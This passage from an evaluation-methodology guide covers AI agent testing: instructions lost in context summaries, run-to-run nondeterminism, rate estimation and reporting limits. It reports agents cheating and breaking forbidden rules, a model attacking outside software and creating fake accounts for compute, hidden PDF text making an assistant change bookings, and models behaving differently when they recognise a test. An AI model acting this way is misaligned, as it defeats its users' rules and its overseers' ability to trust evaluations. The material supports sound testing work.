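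*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries dropped the user's rules in tasks where agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the harness's prompt included an instruction to keep the user's constraints. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5.

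The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries of these sessions lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out the build instructions from its own files, while the instructions about what to leave alone may exist only in the conversation.

When an agent breaks a rule that is missing from its summary, the omission did not necessarily cause the violation. In the program-building runs, agents started cheating before the first summary, so the missing rules cannot explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead an agent to leave the rule out of its summary.

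*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) has a better design for testers who want to establish the cause. It presents the same forbidden request, such as emailing someone outside the company, under four conditions. Across seven models and nine tasks, the agents took the forbidden action in 0% of runs with the rule in view, 30% after a summary, 47% with no rule at all, and 0% with the rule restored after the summary.

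Chen also checked whether length alone could explain the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule in a long conversation without a summary. It broke the rule in 60% of runs that started from a summary omitting it, and in none when the same summary included it. This is good evidence that the missing rule mattered, though the long conversation had only about 5,900 tokens, and much longer ones might cause violations by themselves. Chen also deliberately kept the summaries short. When Chen varied the word limit, the violation rate rose from 7% at 300 words to 28% at 15, so the 30% figure does not apply to products with longer summaries.

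If a product summarises its conversations, replaying the full transcript gives the model text that it no longer had in the original run. Testers should ask the developer for the summaries and when the harness made them, and then replay what the model received.

Souly and colleagues used summaries for another purpose in their tests of GPT-6 Astra for UK AISI: to simulate the later part of a long run without running the earlier part, and to control what the model knew when it started. Most of their runs began with a summary of a long series of failed attempts that had never taken place. Summaries of earlier attempts are normal in long runs, and they had played a part in the security incident at AISI. In a typical run, the next steps suggested in the summary did not include attacking outside software.

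The model might still have attacked only because it started from such a summary. To check, Souly and colleagues wrote other scenarios by hand, without summaries. GPT-6 Astra again took unsanctioned actions, including new kinds such as setting up fake accounts to get free computing time. So its unsanctioned behaviour in general does not require a summary.

The summaries' effect on the rate is unknown. Souly and colleagues warn that the rates from the scenarios with and without summaries are not comparable. The scenarios with summaries stayed closer to the AISI incident. Those without were selected because they often led an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to act out of scope, and they lacked some of the later improvements in realism. The gap between the two rates would combine these differences with any effect of the summaries. Estimating that effect would require running the same scenarios with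 and without a summary.

The tests with summaries also provide little evidence about lost rules. In an example from Souly and colleagues, both the user's message and the summary list the permitted and forbidden networks, so the model had the rule in its context.

### The travel testers' result

The travel testers choose one of the four conversations that ended in a disclosure. They have time to run three of the five conditions ten times each.

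| Condition | Runs with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Continued conversation | 8 of 10 |
| Fresh session, memory off | 0 of 10 |
| Fresh session, memory on | 3 of 10 |
| Replay | Untested |
| Fresh session, environment also reset | Untested |

The disclosures in 8 of 10 runs are consistent with the earlier 4 of 60. The sixty runs were separate conversations, while these ten all continue a single conversation that the testers chose because it had led to a disclosure. The new figure measures how reliably that conversation leads to a disclosure, so the company cannot use it to estimate how often customers will encounter one.

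Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups, helps to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. If the condition made no difference and the eight disclosures fell at random among the twenty runs in the first two rows, all eight would land in the same group of ten with a probability of about 0.0007, so chance is a poor explanation for a result of 8 against 0.

If memory made no difference, all three disclosures would still fall in the same group about 21% of the time, so the results do not clearly separate memory on from memory off. If twenty new runs in each group gave 6 disclosures against 0, that probability would fall to about 2%. The true disclosure rate with memory off could also be fairly high and still produce 0 of 10, so that result does not mean disclosure is impossible.

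The clear contrast has a weakness, because memory was on in the continued conversation and off in the fresh session. With memory on in both, the comparison is 8 against 3, and the probability is about 0.07. The testers have good evidence that something carried over affects the behaviour, but they have not shown that the conversation alone is enough to produce it. The replay would be the most useful next test. Resetting the environment can wait, because the leftover files and accounts produced no disclosures on their own in ten runs.

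These results support some sentences and rule out others that sound similar.

| The report may print | The report may not print | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Starting from one conversation, the assistant disclosed the itinerary in 8 of 10 continuations, and in 0 of 10 fresh sessions with memory off." | "The assistant discloses itineraries in 80% of long conversations." | All ten runs continued one conversation, which the testers chose for its disclosure |
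| "The difference points to the earlier conversation, stored memory or both." | "The earlier conversation caused the disclosure." | The contrast changed both |
| "The assistant also disclosed the itinerary in 3 of 10 fresh sessions with memory on." | "The problem disappears in a new session." | It appeared in three new sessions |
| "Ten runs per condition were too few to show whether memory changes the rate in fresh sessions." | "Memory makes no difference", or "Memory caused the three disclosures." | An unclear contrast supports neither claim |

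If the testers had run no fresh sessions, they could still report the disclosure as a finding by writing, "We saw the disclosure only late in conversations. We did not try the same request in a fresh session, so we do not know whether the disclosure depends on the earlier messages." They would have no basis for writing that it "occurs only in long conversations", because they never looked for it anywhere else. If they had wanted to run a fresh session but the company gave them no way to clear the assistant's memory, that condition would be blocked, and the report should include the date of their request.

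## Rerunning a test and reporting how often a behaviour appears

The travel testers spent two of their ten days confirming that hidden text in a PDF could make the assistant change a booking. They took one of the seven runs where this had happened, restored the test account to its earlier state, and repeated the run ten times with the same PDF, message and settings. The assistant changed the booking in three of the ten reruns.

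The finding still holds even though seven of the ten reruns were clean, because the booking database recorded the original change. But the claim that "the assistant obeys hidden text in this PDF" is too simple, because it didn't do so every time. The company will want to know how often the assistant obeys the text, and ten reruns give only a rough estimate.

### Why identical input can give different output

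A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same input always gives the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

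The trouble starts because computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after each addition. In a three-digit example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, 1,230 plus 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the computer stores as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. The lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

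The same prompt can produce different answers because the order in which the software adds numbers can change with the server's workload, which changes the rounding. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the software may split up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A busy server forms larger batches, so a tester's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Those people's requests affect only the rounding, and their messages don't leak into the answer. Another common explanation is that the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong, because the calculations that produce a model's answer normally add in a fixed order for a given workload.

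The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from different text.

To measure this, the lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the model's calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

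Small differences between runs matter more when the model is an agent, because it acts on what it has written. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. These small differences then grew into different approaches to the problem.

### What testers can hold fixed

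Two widely used programs for running open models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer a deterministic mode that removes the effect of batch size on outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each. One prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every test in deterministic mode produced only one. The deterministic mode slowed SGLang by about 34% on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

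In late 2026 the mode is still off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. It also works at temperatures above 0 if the tester supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar feature as in beta and lists the models and hardware it supports. In *Batch-invariance*, a student seminar report, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that none of the small models they tried gave consistent results with the first version of vLLM's feature, though they did not try the model named in its announcement. Testers should therefore check such a mode before relying on it, which they can do simply by sending the same prompt alone and then during heavy traffic.

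None of this helps the travel testers, because the vendor runs the model. Anthropic's *Glossary* says that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, including when the model is accessed through another company's cloud service. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default, so testers cannot turn off the random draw.

An older guide, OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, promises only a "best effort" to repeat an answer for the same seed. It tells users to watch the "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI alters the configuration behind the model. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed parameter. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI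 has marked it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another.

Even where temperature 0 is available, it may be the wrong setting for measuring a rate. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Testers who lower the temperature to get more consistent results may therefore be measuring a system that no customer uses. They should estimate rates under the product's normal settings and keep deterministic runs for finding out why something went wrong.

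### Other things that change between runs

A provider can update a model without changing its name. When Encarnación and colleagues compared the chat page with the API, they used a model identifier ending in "latest", which may refer to a different version a month later. Testers should use an identifier for one fixed version if the provider offers one.

Default settings can also change between models. The effort level controls how much a model thinks before answering. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that don't specify an effort level run at "medium" on this model, whereas they ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5. If a test script doesn't set the effort level, a team that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 by updating only the model's name also changes the effort level. Developers can also arrange for another model to answer when a safety classifier declines a request.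 If testers don't record which model replied, they may attribute one model's behaviour to another.

According to the same page, the API checks whether anything before the model's recorded thinking has changed, and may return an error if it has. A test that replays a recorded conversation with some of the assistant's earlier replies deleted could therefore fail.

Tools add another source of variation between runs. A hotel can sell its last room, a slow search can time out, a live web page can change, and the same search terms may return different pages. In Encarnación and colleagues' study, turning on web search made answers less consistent in three of four comparisons. On the bias questions, the share of prompts that didn't get the same answer in all three runs rose from 14.7% to 21.2% on the chat page and from 13.1% to 19.2% through the API. On the safety questions, it rose from 6.4% to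 12.8% through the API but fell from 12.3% to 8.4% on the chat page, so testers can't assume that search will make a system less repeatable.

An automated grader (a program or second model that decides whether a run shows the behaviour) can also give different verdicts on the same transcript. Testers can measure this by grading each transcript twice. A grader that is too coarse hides differences between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scoring method that gave different runs the same score. The close agreement between repeats showed that the scorer was stable, but it is not evidence that the agent behaved consistently.

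Someone who wants to repeat a test later needs most of the following.

| What to record | What could otherwise differ unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, date and time of each run, and system fingerprint if there is one | The version of the model |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, seed, effort level and length limit | Defaults that the provider has changed |
| Access route, filters and any fallback model | The route to the model, or the model that answered |
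| Standing instructions, tools and their versions | The harness |
| Memory, files and accounts at the start | Material left by earlier runs |
| Copies of web pages and tool results | Live content |
| Serving software, version, hardware and batch mode, if the testers run the model | The order of additions |
| Grader's version, instructions and threshold | What counts as the behaviour |
| Runs planned, runs completed and the reason for each exclusion | Crashed or discarded runs |

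Outside testers often cannot fill in every row. If the vendor won't disclose its serving software, the testers can write "not disclosed" so that a later team doesn't assume both tests used the same software.

### How much agents vary in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings on 500 programming tasks, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each combination of model, harness and temperature, they compared the highest and lowest of the ten overall scores. The gap ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably narrow it. If a developer runs each version once and reports a two-point improvement, the difference may be only variation between runs.

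Overall scores hide most of the variation between runs, because tasks that go better on one run partly offset tasks that go worse. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gave eight agents three runs each at making software faster. An agent's overall score typically varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between runs, but its reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. The ranking of the agents barely changed, so a few runs may be enough to rank systems but too few to predict what one of them will do on a given task.

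*AgentLens* (2026) shows the same contrast more starkly. Over five repeats with one coding agent, the overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet of 32 test situations, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. That is half of the situations, although *AgentLens* describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points. Most of the variation came from whether the agent finished the task, and less from the judges' scores.

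A model's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary office software, one model's scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the researchers reset the software to an identical state before each run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its scores to differences between repeated runs, and the rest to the choice of model and other settings. Repeated runs agreed closely on some of its tasks and much less on others, so some tasks may need more runs than others.

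These studies measure how often models complete tasks, while a safety tester usually looks for rarer behaviour, but one of their measures is also useful in safety testing. Programmers use "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" for the chance that all *k* do. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time.

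For a harmful behaviour, the first measure applies when an attacker can try again. The travel assistant disclosed an itinerary in 4 of 60 chat-window runs, or about 7%. If that were the true rate and attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one disclosure. The testers should report the rate per attempt and say whether anything stops a customer from retrying.

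### Four outcomes of a rerun

A rerun can end in four ways, and the report should say which one applies to each finding.

| Outcome | When it applies | How the testers could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exactly | Every rerun gave the same output | "With a fixed seed and deterministic software, all ten reruns gave the same output." |
| Repeated at a measured rate | The output varied, and the behaviour appeared in some or all of the reruns | "The assistant changed the booking in 3 of 10 reruns." |
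| Not repeated in *n* tries | The behaviour appeared in none of the reruns | "We saw the change once. It did not recur in ten reruns." |
| Could not be rerun | The testers no longer had the same system or conditions | "We saw the change once. The vendor replaced the model before we could repeat the run." |

An exact repeat is good evidence that the testers recorded everything that affected the result, and it lets an engineer study the failure for as long as needed. But it gives little evidence of how often the failure occurs. With the randomness fixed, every rerun produces the same result, so a thousand reruns count as one observation. That observation also covers only the exact input tested, and the assistant may behave differently if the attacker changes a word in the PDF.

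If the booking changed in all ten reruns with varying text, that would be a measured rate. It would suggest that the behaviour is common, but not that it is certain, because a behaviour with a true rate of 74% would still appear in all ten independent runs about 5% of the time.

A behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten reruns, so its absence doesn't show that the first observation was a mistake. The observation may still have been wrong, for instance if the grader misread the transcript, and the testers should check that. If the booking database confirms the original change, the finding is valid even if the behaviour doesn't recur.

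Sometimes testers can't rerun a test, as in the Hugging Face case, where the model had been deactivated. They can still report what they saw, give their evidence and explain why they couldn't rerun the test, but they can't estimate how often the behaviour appears.

### The uncertainty around a rate

Three changed bookings in ten reruns give an estimate of 30%, but the result is reasonably compatible with any rate in the exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval, from about 7% to 65%. Three or more changes would happen less than 2.5% of the time if the true rate were below 7%, as would three or fewer if it were above 65%.

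That is a wide range, and readers can't see it if the report gives only "30%". With 30 changes in 100 reruns, the interval would shrink to about 21% to 40%. The travel testers can recommend a repair without that precision, but they would need it to claim that a repair had worked, since a drop from 3 in 10 to 1 in 10 could easily be luck.

The testers should leave the discovery run out of the estimate. They chose that run because the assistant had changed a booking in it, so it was certain to count as a hit. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the testers might still come across a single case, and then ten reruns would almost certainly not show the behaviour. Counting the discovery run would give 1 of 11, or 9%, which is about ninety times too high. The report can state the two results separately, as in "seen once during exploration, then in 3 of 10 planned reruns".

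If testers rerun a test until the behaviour returns and then stop, the last run always shows the behaviour, so the proportion of runs that show it tends to be higher than the true rate. They can avoid this by choosing the number of reruns beforehand and completing them all.

### When nothing appears

A series of runs in which a behaviour never appears puts an upper limit on how common it is likely to be. If the behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Any higher rate would have produced at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time. For more than about twenty runs, 3/*n* is a close enough approximation to the bound.

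| Clean runs | Example | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fresh sessions with memory off | 26% |
| 20 | French-language use | 14% |
| 30 | Booking search | 9.5% |
| 50 | Refund tool | 5.8% |
| 60 | Refund tool with ten more attempts | 4.9% |
| 300 | None in the travel evaluation | 1.0% |

The refund tool's 50 clean attempts are among the best results in the evaluation, but they cannot rule out an improper refund request in one in twenty attempts. If 200 people a day tried the same tricks, that rate would produce ten improper requests a day. To lower the upper bound on the rate to 1%, the testers would need about 300 clean attempts.

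Some statistical programs print the upper end of a two-sided interval instead, which for ten clean runs is 31% rather than 26%. Both figures are correct, so evaluators should state which one they report.

The bound applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made, so it doesn't cover a customer who tries a cleverer trick. It also depends on the grader noticing every occurrence and on the runs being independent, which they often aren't in agent tests.

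### Repeated scenarios

Suppose the testers add ten attempts to the refund tests and have 60 clean runs. If each run used a different scenario, the bound on the share of scenarios that would lead to an improper request is 4.9%. But they may have written only six scenarios, such as a cancelled flight or a double payment, and run each ten times. If the assistant always behaves the same way within a scenario, the nine repeats of each add no information, so the testers have only six observations and the bound is about 39%.

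Most cases lie between these two figures. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which used up to 64 trials per question, recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than between repeats of the same question. It is 1 if repeats always agree and questions differ, and close to 0 if repeats of one question are no more alike than runs of different questions.

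Statisticians can use the correlation between repeats to estimate the equivalent number of independent runs. With ten repeats per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, sixty runs are equivalent to about 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 16, independent runs, and the upper bound on the behaviour's rate is roughly 17%. But if the behaviour never appears in the sixty runs, testers can't calculate the correlation from them because the results are all the same. They would have to use a value from similar tests or report both extremes: "at most 4.9% if all runs were independent, and at most 39% if repeats of a scenario always agree".

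When the behaviour does appear, *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and contexts, and reporting the uncertainty from automated judges separately. Resampling whole tasks keeps the repeats of each task together, so the calculation doesn't treat them as independent.

With a fixed budget, testers usually learn more about the refund tool by running sixty scenarios once each than by running six scenarios ten times each. Repeating a scenario is better when they already have a finding and want to know how reliably one input triggers it.

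### Behaviours too rare to meet in an ordinary test

Refusals can be as unstable as other responses, so one refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse again. In Encarnación and colleagues' study, the model refused only four of the 401 questions in any run, and it refused three of those in just one of three runs. The researchers argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by resubmitting the question. That claim is too strong for evidence from a few refusals to ordinary multiple-choice questions, and a guardrail that stops most attempts still slows an attacker down.

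In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

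The comparison varies both the temperature and the number of answers, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. The results also depend on an automated judge that classified millions of answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure was much lower, so the judge was probably more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even so, a model can refuse a request a hundred times and still comply eventually.

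Few teams can run each request 10,000 times, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which needs fewer runs. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often. They sample answers from this version and have the judge mark the harmful ones. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight across all the sampled answers estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers.

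For example, suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each harmful answer. The estimate is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure that rate. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals and probabilities, which the travel testers don't have. It could also miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely writes.

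*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each of 100 to 1,000 test requests is to produce a given behaviour, and uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how often much larger numbers of requests will produce it. In experiments on specific harmful outputs, such as keywords from instructions for dangerous substances, the forecasts worked even for behaviours that had not appeared in the evaluation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that forecasting how risk grows with use differs from estimating the probability of one rare event. A report that uses either method should state which it estimated, because a low probability for one request doesn't mean a low risk across a million different ones.

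### Reworded inputs and other surfaces

Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One wording might give a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and another once in 100, and repeating the first would never reveal the difference. Once the travel testers confirm that the PDF works, they should therefore use some of their remaining runs to try new wordings of the hidden text, and report the count for each wording as well as the total.

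The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a different interface. The upper bound for clean runs assumes that every run comes from the same process. If the testers made their refund attempts through the chat window, the formula doesn't account for anything the mobile app does differently. Encarnación and colleagues found such differences when they compared ChatGPT's page with the API.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove a general version of this point for tests and ordinary use. They imagine one model that shows a behaviour every time in test-like conditions and never in ordinary use, and another that shows it half the time in both. Averaging over an equal mix of the two conditions gives 50% for each model, however many runs are included, so separate results for each condition are needed to distinguish the models.

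Findings by Anthropic suggest why test conditions might matter. Researchers looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test, and found them in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to take part. This makes it riskier to assume that a rate measured in testing will hold for customers, although recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one.

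If the travel testers had an hour left, they would therefore learn more from twenty refund attempts in the mobile app than from another hundred in the chat window. If the behaviour never appeared in those twenty runs, the upper bound on its rate would be a loose 14%, but it would apply to the app.

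## Wording the conclusion and the limits

After ten days, the travel testers have a table of twelve surfaces, with counts for the ones they tested and a short record for each one that was blocked. The product manager may read only the first paragraph of their report, so the testers need to say there what the assistant did and how far the missing tests limit any conclusion about the untested parts. Financial auditors have a rule for a similar problem, when they can't examine part of a company's accounts.

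### Qualified and disclaimed opinions

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. Sometimes the auditor cannot get the evidence needed to form that opinion. A fire may have destroyed the records, the company may have appointed the auditor too late to watch the stock count, or managers may have kept the auditor out of the warehouse.

Under *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the auditor then considers whether a material matter, meaning one important enough to affect people who rely on the accounts, involves evidence of an error or only a lack of evidence. The auditor also considers whether its actual or possible effect is *pervasive*. An effect is pervasive if it goes beyond specific items, if the items it touches make up a substantial share of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand the accounts.

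| What the auditor has | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Not enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts "except for" the matter, or "except for the possible effects" of it if the evidence is missing. An adverse opinion means the accounts are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why. IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, revised its *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) in May and kept the same rule for financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

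By this logic, the broken payment sandbox is a confined gap. The testers don't know whether a legitimate refund reaches the right account, but their other results don't depend on it. The missing email login is a wider gap, because hidden text in any uploaded PDF might make the assistant send an itinerary to a stranger. The nightly jobs change bookings while no customer is watching, and a large share of customers may use the mobile app. Together, these gaps are pervasive, so the testers should give no overall judgement of the assistant. Even one gap can be enough, as in one of the standard's illustrations, where the auditor disclaims an opinion because of a single element of the accounts.

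Some detailed auditing rules also apply to AI testing. An auditor who can get the evidence another way has no scope limitation. For the travel testers, the refund log provided that evidence while the payment sandbox was down. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any known errors, and the testers must also report the disclosed itineraries and changed bookings.

Auditors may not give a clean opinion on one part of the accounts alongside a disclaimer on the whole, because the two would contradict each other. A complete ban on reporting favorable partial results would be too strict for AI testers, since readers should know about fifty refund attempts without a failure. But the testers should put that result in the body of the report, with the count, because readers would take it as reassurance in the opening paragraph.

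If managers impose a limit after the audit has begun, the auditor asks them to remove it. If they refuse, the auditor takes the matter to those who oversee the managers and looks for other evidence. If the gap is still pervasive, the auditor withdraws where possible, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The travel testers asked the company twice for the email login, and could have made a third request to whoever signs off the release.

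### Where the comparison with auditing fails

An auditor judges accounts against a published framework, but AI testers have no agreed standard for how many disclosures in 60 conversations would be acceptable. They therefore have no criteria to support a conclusion such as "except for the email tool, the assistant is safe".

The company and the testers can agree on a threshold before testing starts, and the testers can then report whether the assistant met it. Readers still have to decide whether the threshold was strict enough.

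Testers can also compare the system with earlier ones. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's assessments page, reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. (Scheming means covertly pursuing misaligned goals.) This wording needs no pass mark, but it only helps readers who know how risky the older models were. Risk could also grow through a series of increases that are each too small to count as substantial.

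Gaps also interact more often in AI systems than in audits. An auditor may disclaim an opinion because several uncertainties might combine, but only in "extremely rare circumstances". In the travel assistant, one of the most obvious risks is such a combination, where a PDF leads the assistant to send an email.

"Except for" would be particularly misleading after a repair. The gaps in testing barely affect the release decision now, because the assistant has already disclosed itineraries and changed bookings. They will matter most once the company repairs both faults and wants to say that the assistant has no known problems. The testers should therefore word their limits so that they also apply to a repaired version.

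### Apollo Research's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Apollo Research issued what an auditor would call a disclaimer. Anthropic had given it an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, contains a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed.

Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Developing these would have taken significant time, so Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. The summary ends with the statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

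Without that last sentence, "Apollo found no egregious misalignment" would still have been true, but many readers would have taken it as a good result. Apollo's own list is just as clear: "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6."

Nobody had blocked Apollo's access to the model, but reading more of the same transcripts would not have shown how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Apollo did not run the further experiments because it lacked time. The summary does not include who set the schedule.

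UK AISI tested an early snapshot of the same model for three working days and reported finding no instances of it sabotaging safety research "on our task suite". In a paragraph on limitations, the institute added that the model might sabotage research very rarely, wait until it was confident of not being caught, or behave differently because it recognised the test.

AISI's figures support the last concern. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked it directly, it identified a single interaction as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Its transcripts therefore contained fewer signs of suspicion even though it was better at recognising tests.

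Both decisions seem defensible. AISI asked a narrower question, compared the model with two others and limited its conclusion to the tasks it ran. Apollo was looking for evidence about alignment in general and did not think its tests could provide it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an outside check of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 poses little risk of sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because METR expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial. Some of METR's confidence also came from outside the tests. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

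### Restricted claims

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some claims more than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose examining each claim separately, using TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). The audit produces a *restricted claim*. The auditor prints the developer's original claim verbatim beside the narrower claim that the evidence supports, and explains why they differ.

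The auditor first records which behaviour the claim concerns, how to score it and whether a higher or lower score is safer. Next, the auditor builds a version of the test that resembles ordinary use and checks whether people who don't know which version is which can tell them apart. The auditor then runs the same model on both versions and removes suspicious details one at a time to see which ones change its behaviour.

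Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the Evaluation Differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of the behaviour in test-like conditions, P_D is the rate in ordinary use, and ED is P_T minus P_D. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it schemes in no more than 10% of ordinary use. If other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in ordinary use, ED is −20 points, and the rate in ordinary use would be 5 + 20 = 25%. The claim would then be false, even though the test result seemed to support it.

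One confirmed case proves that a model *can* do something, whether or not the model recognised the test. If it may have recognised the test, the auditor has to weaken any claim about how often the behaviour occurs, and may have to drop any claim that the rate stays below a limit. If the auditor cannot estimate how much recognising the test affected the result, claims about the rate are undetermined, and the auditor states what evidence would settle them.

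Vishwarupe and colleagues apply this to work by OpenAI and Apollo on training models not to scheme. After the training, models took fewer covert actions in tests, but covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. The restricted claim is that the training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, and that this result alone cannot establish a lasting reduction in ordinary use.

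The travel testers could restrict their own claims in the same way.

| Original claim | Restricted claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Hidden text in a PDF can make the assistant change a booking." | No change | The booking database confirms seven cases |
| "The assistant obeys hidden text 17.5% of the time." | "The assistant obeyed hidden text in 7 of 40 test runs. The rate among real customers may be higher or lower." | The invented customers and documents may have looked like a test |
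| "The assistant does not request refunds that customers are not owed." | "The assistant requested none in 50 test attempts. We did not compare these with ordinary use." | The assistant may be more careful when it suspects a test |

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. METR counted Opus 4.6's deceptive behaviour in a simulated vending business as misaligned, but found it less worrying because the model occasionally indicated it thought it was in a game.

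Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied TRACE only to incidents that developers had already published. The auditor also has to decide what ordinary use looks like, and if the developer alone decides this, whatever the developer wanted to claim may pass the audit. Developers could also reword a claim until it passes. Printing the original claim makes rewording easier to notice, and testers can do this even if they cannot measure the difference.

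### Wording redactions and attestations

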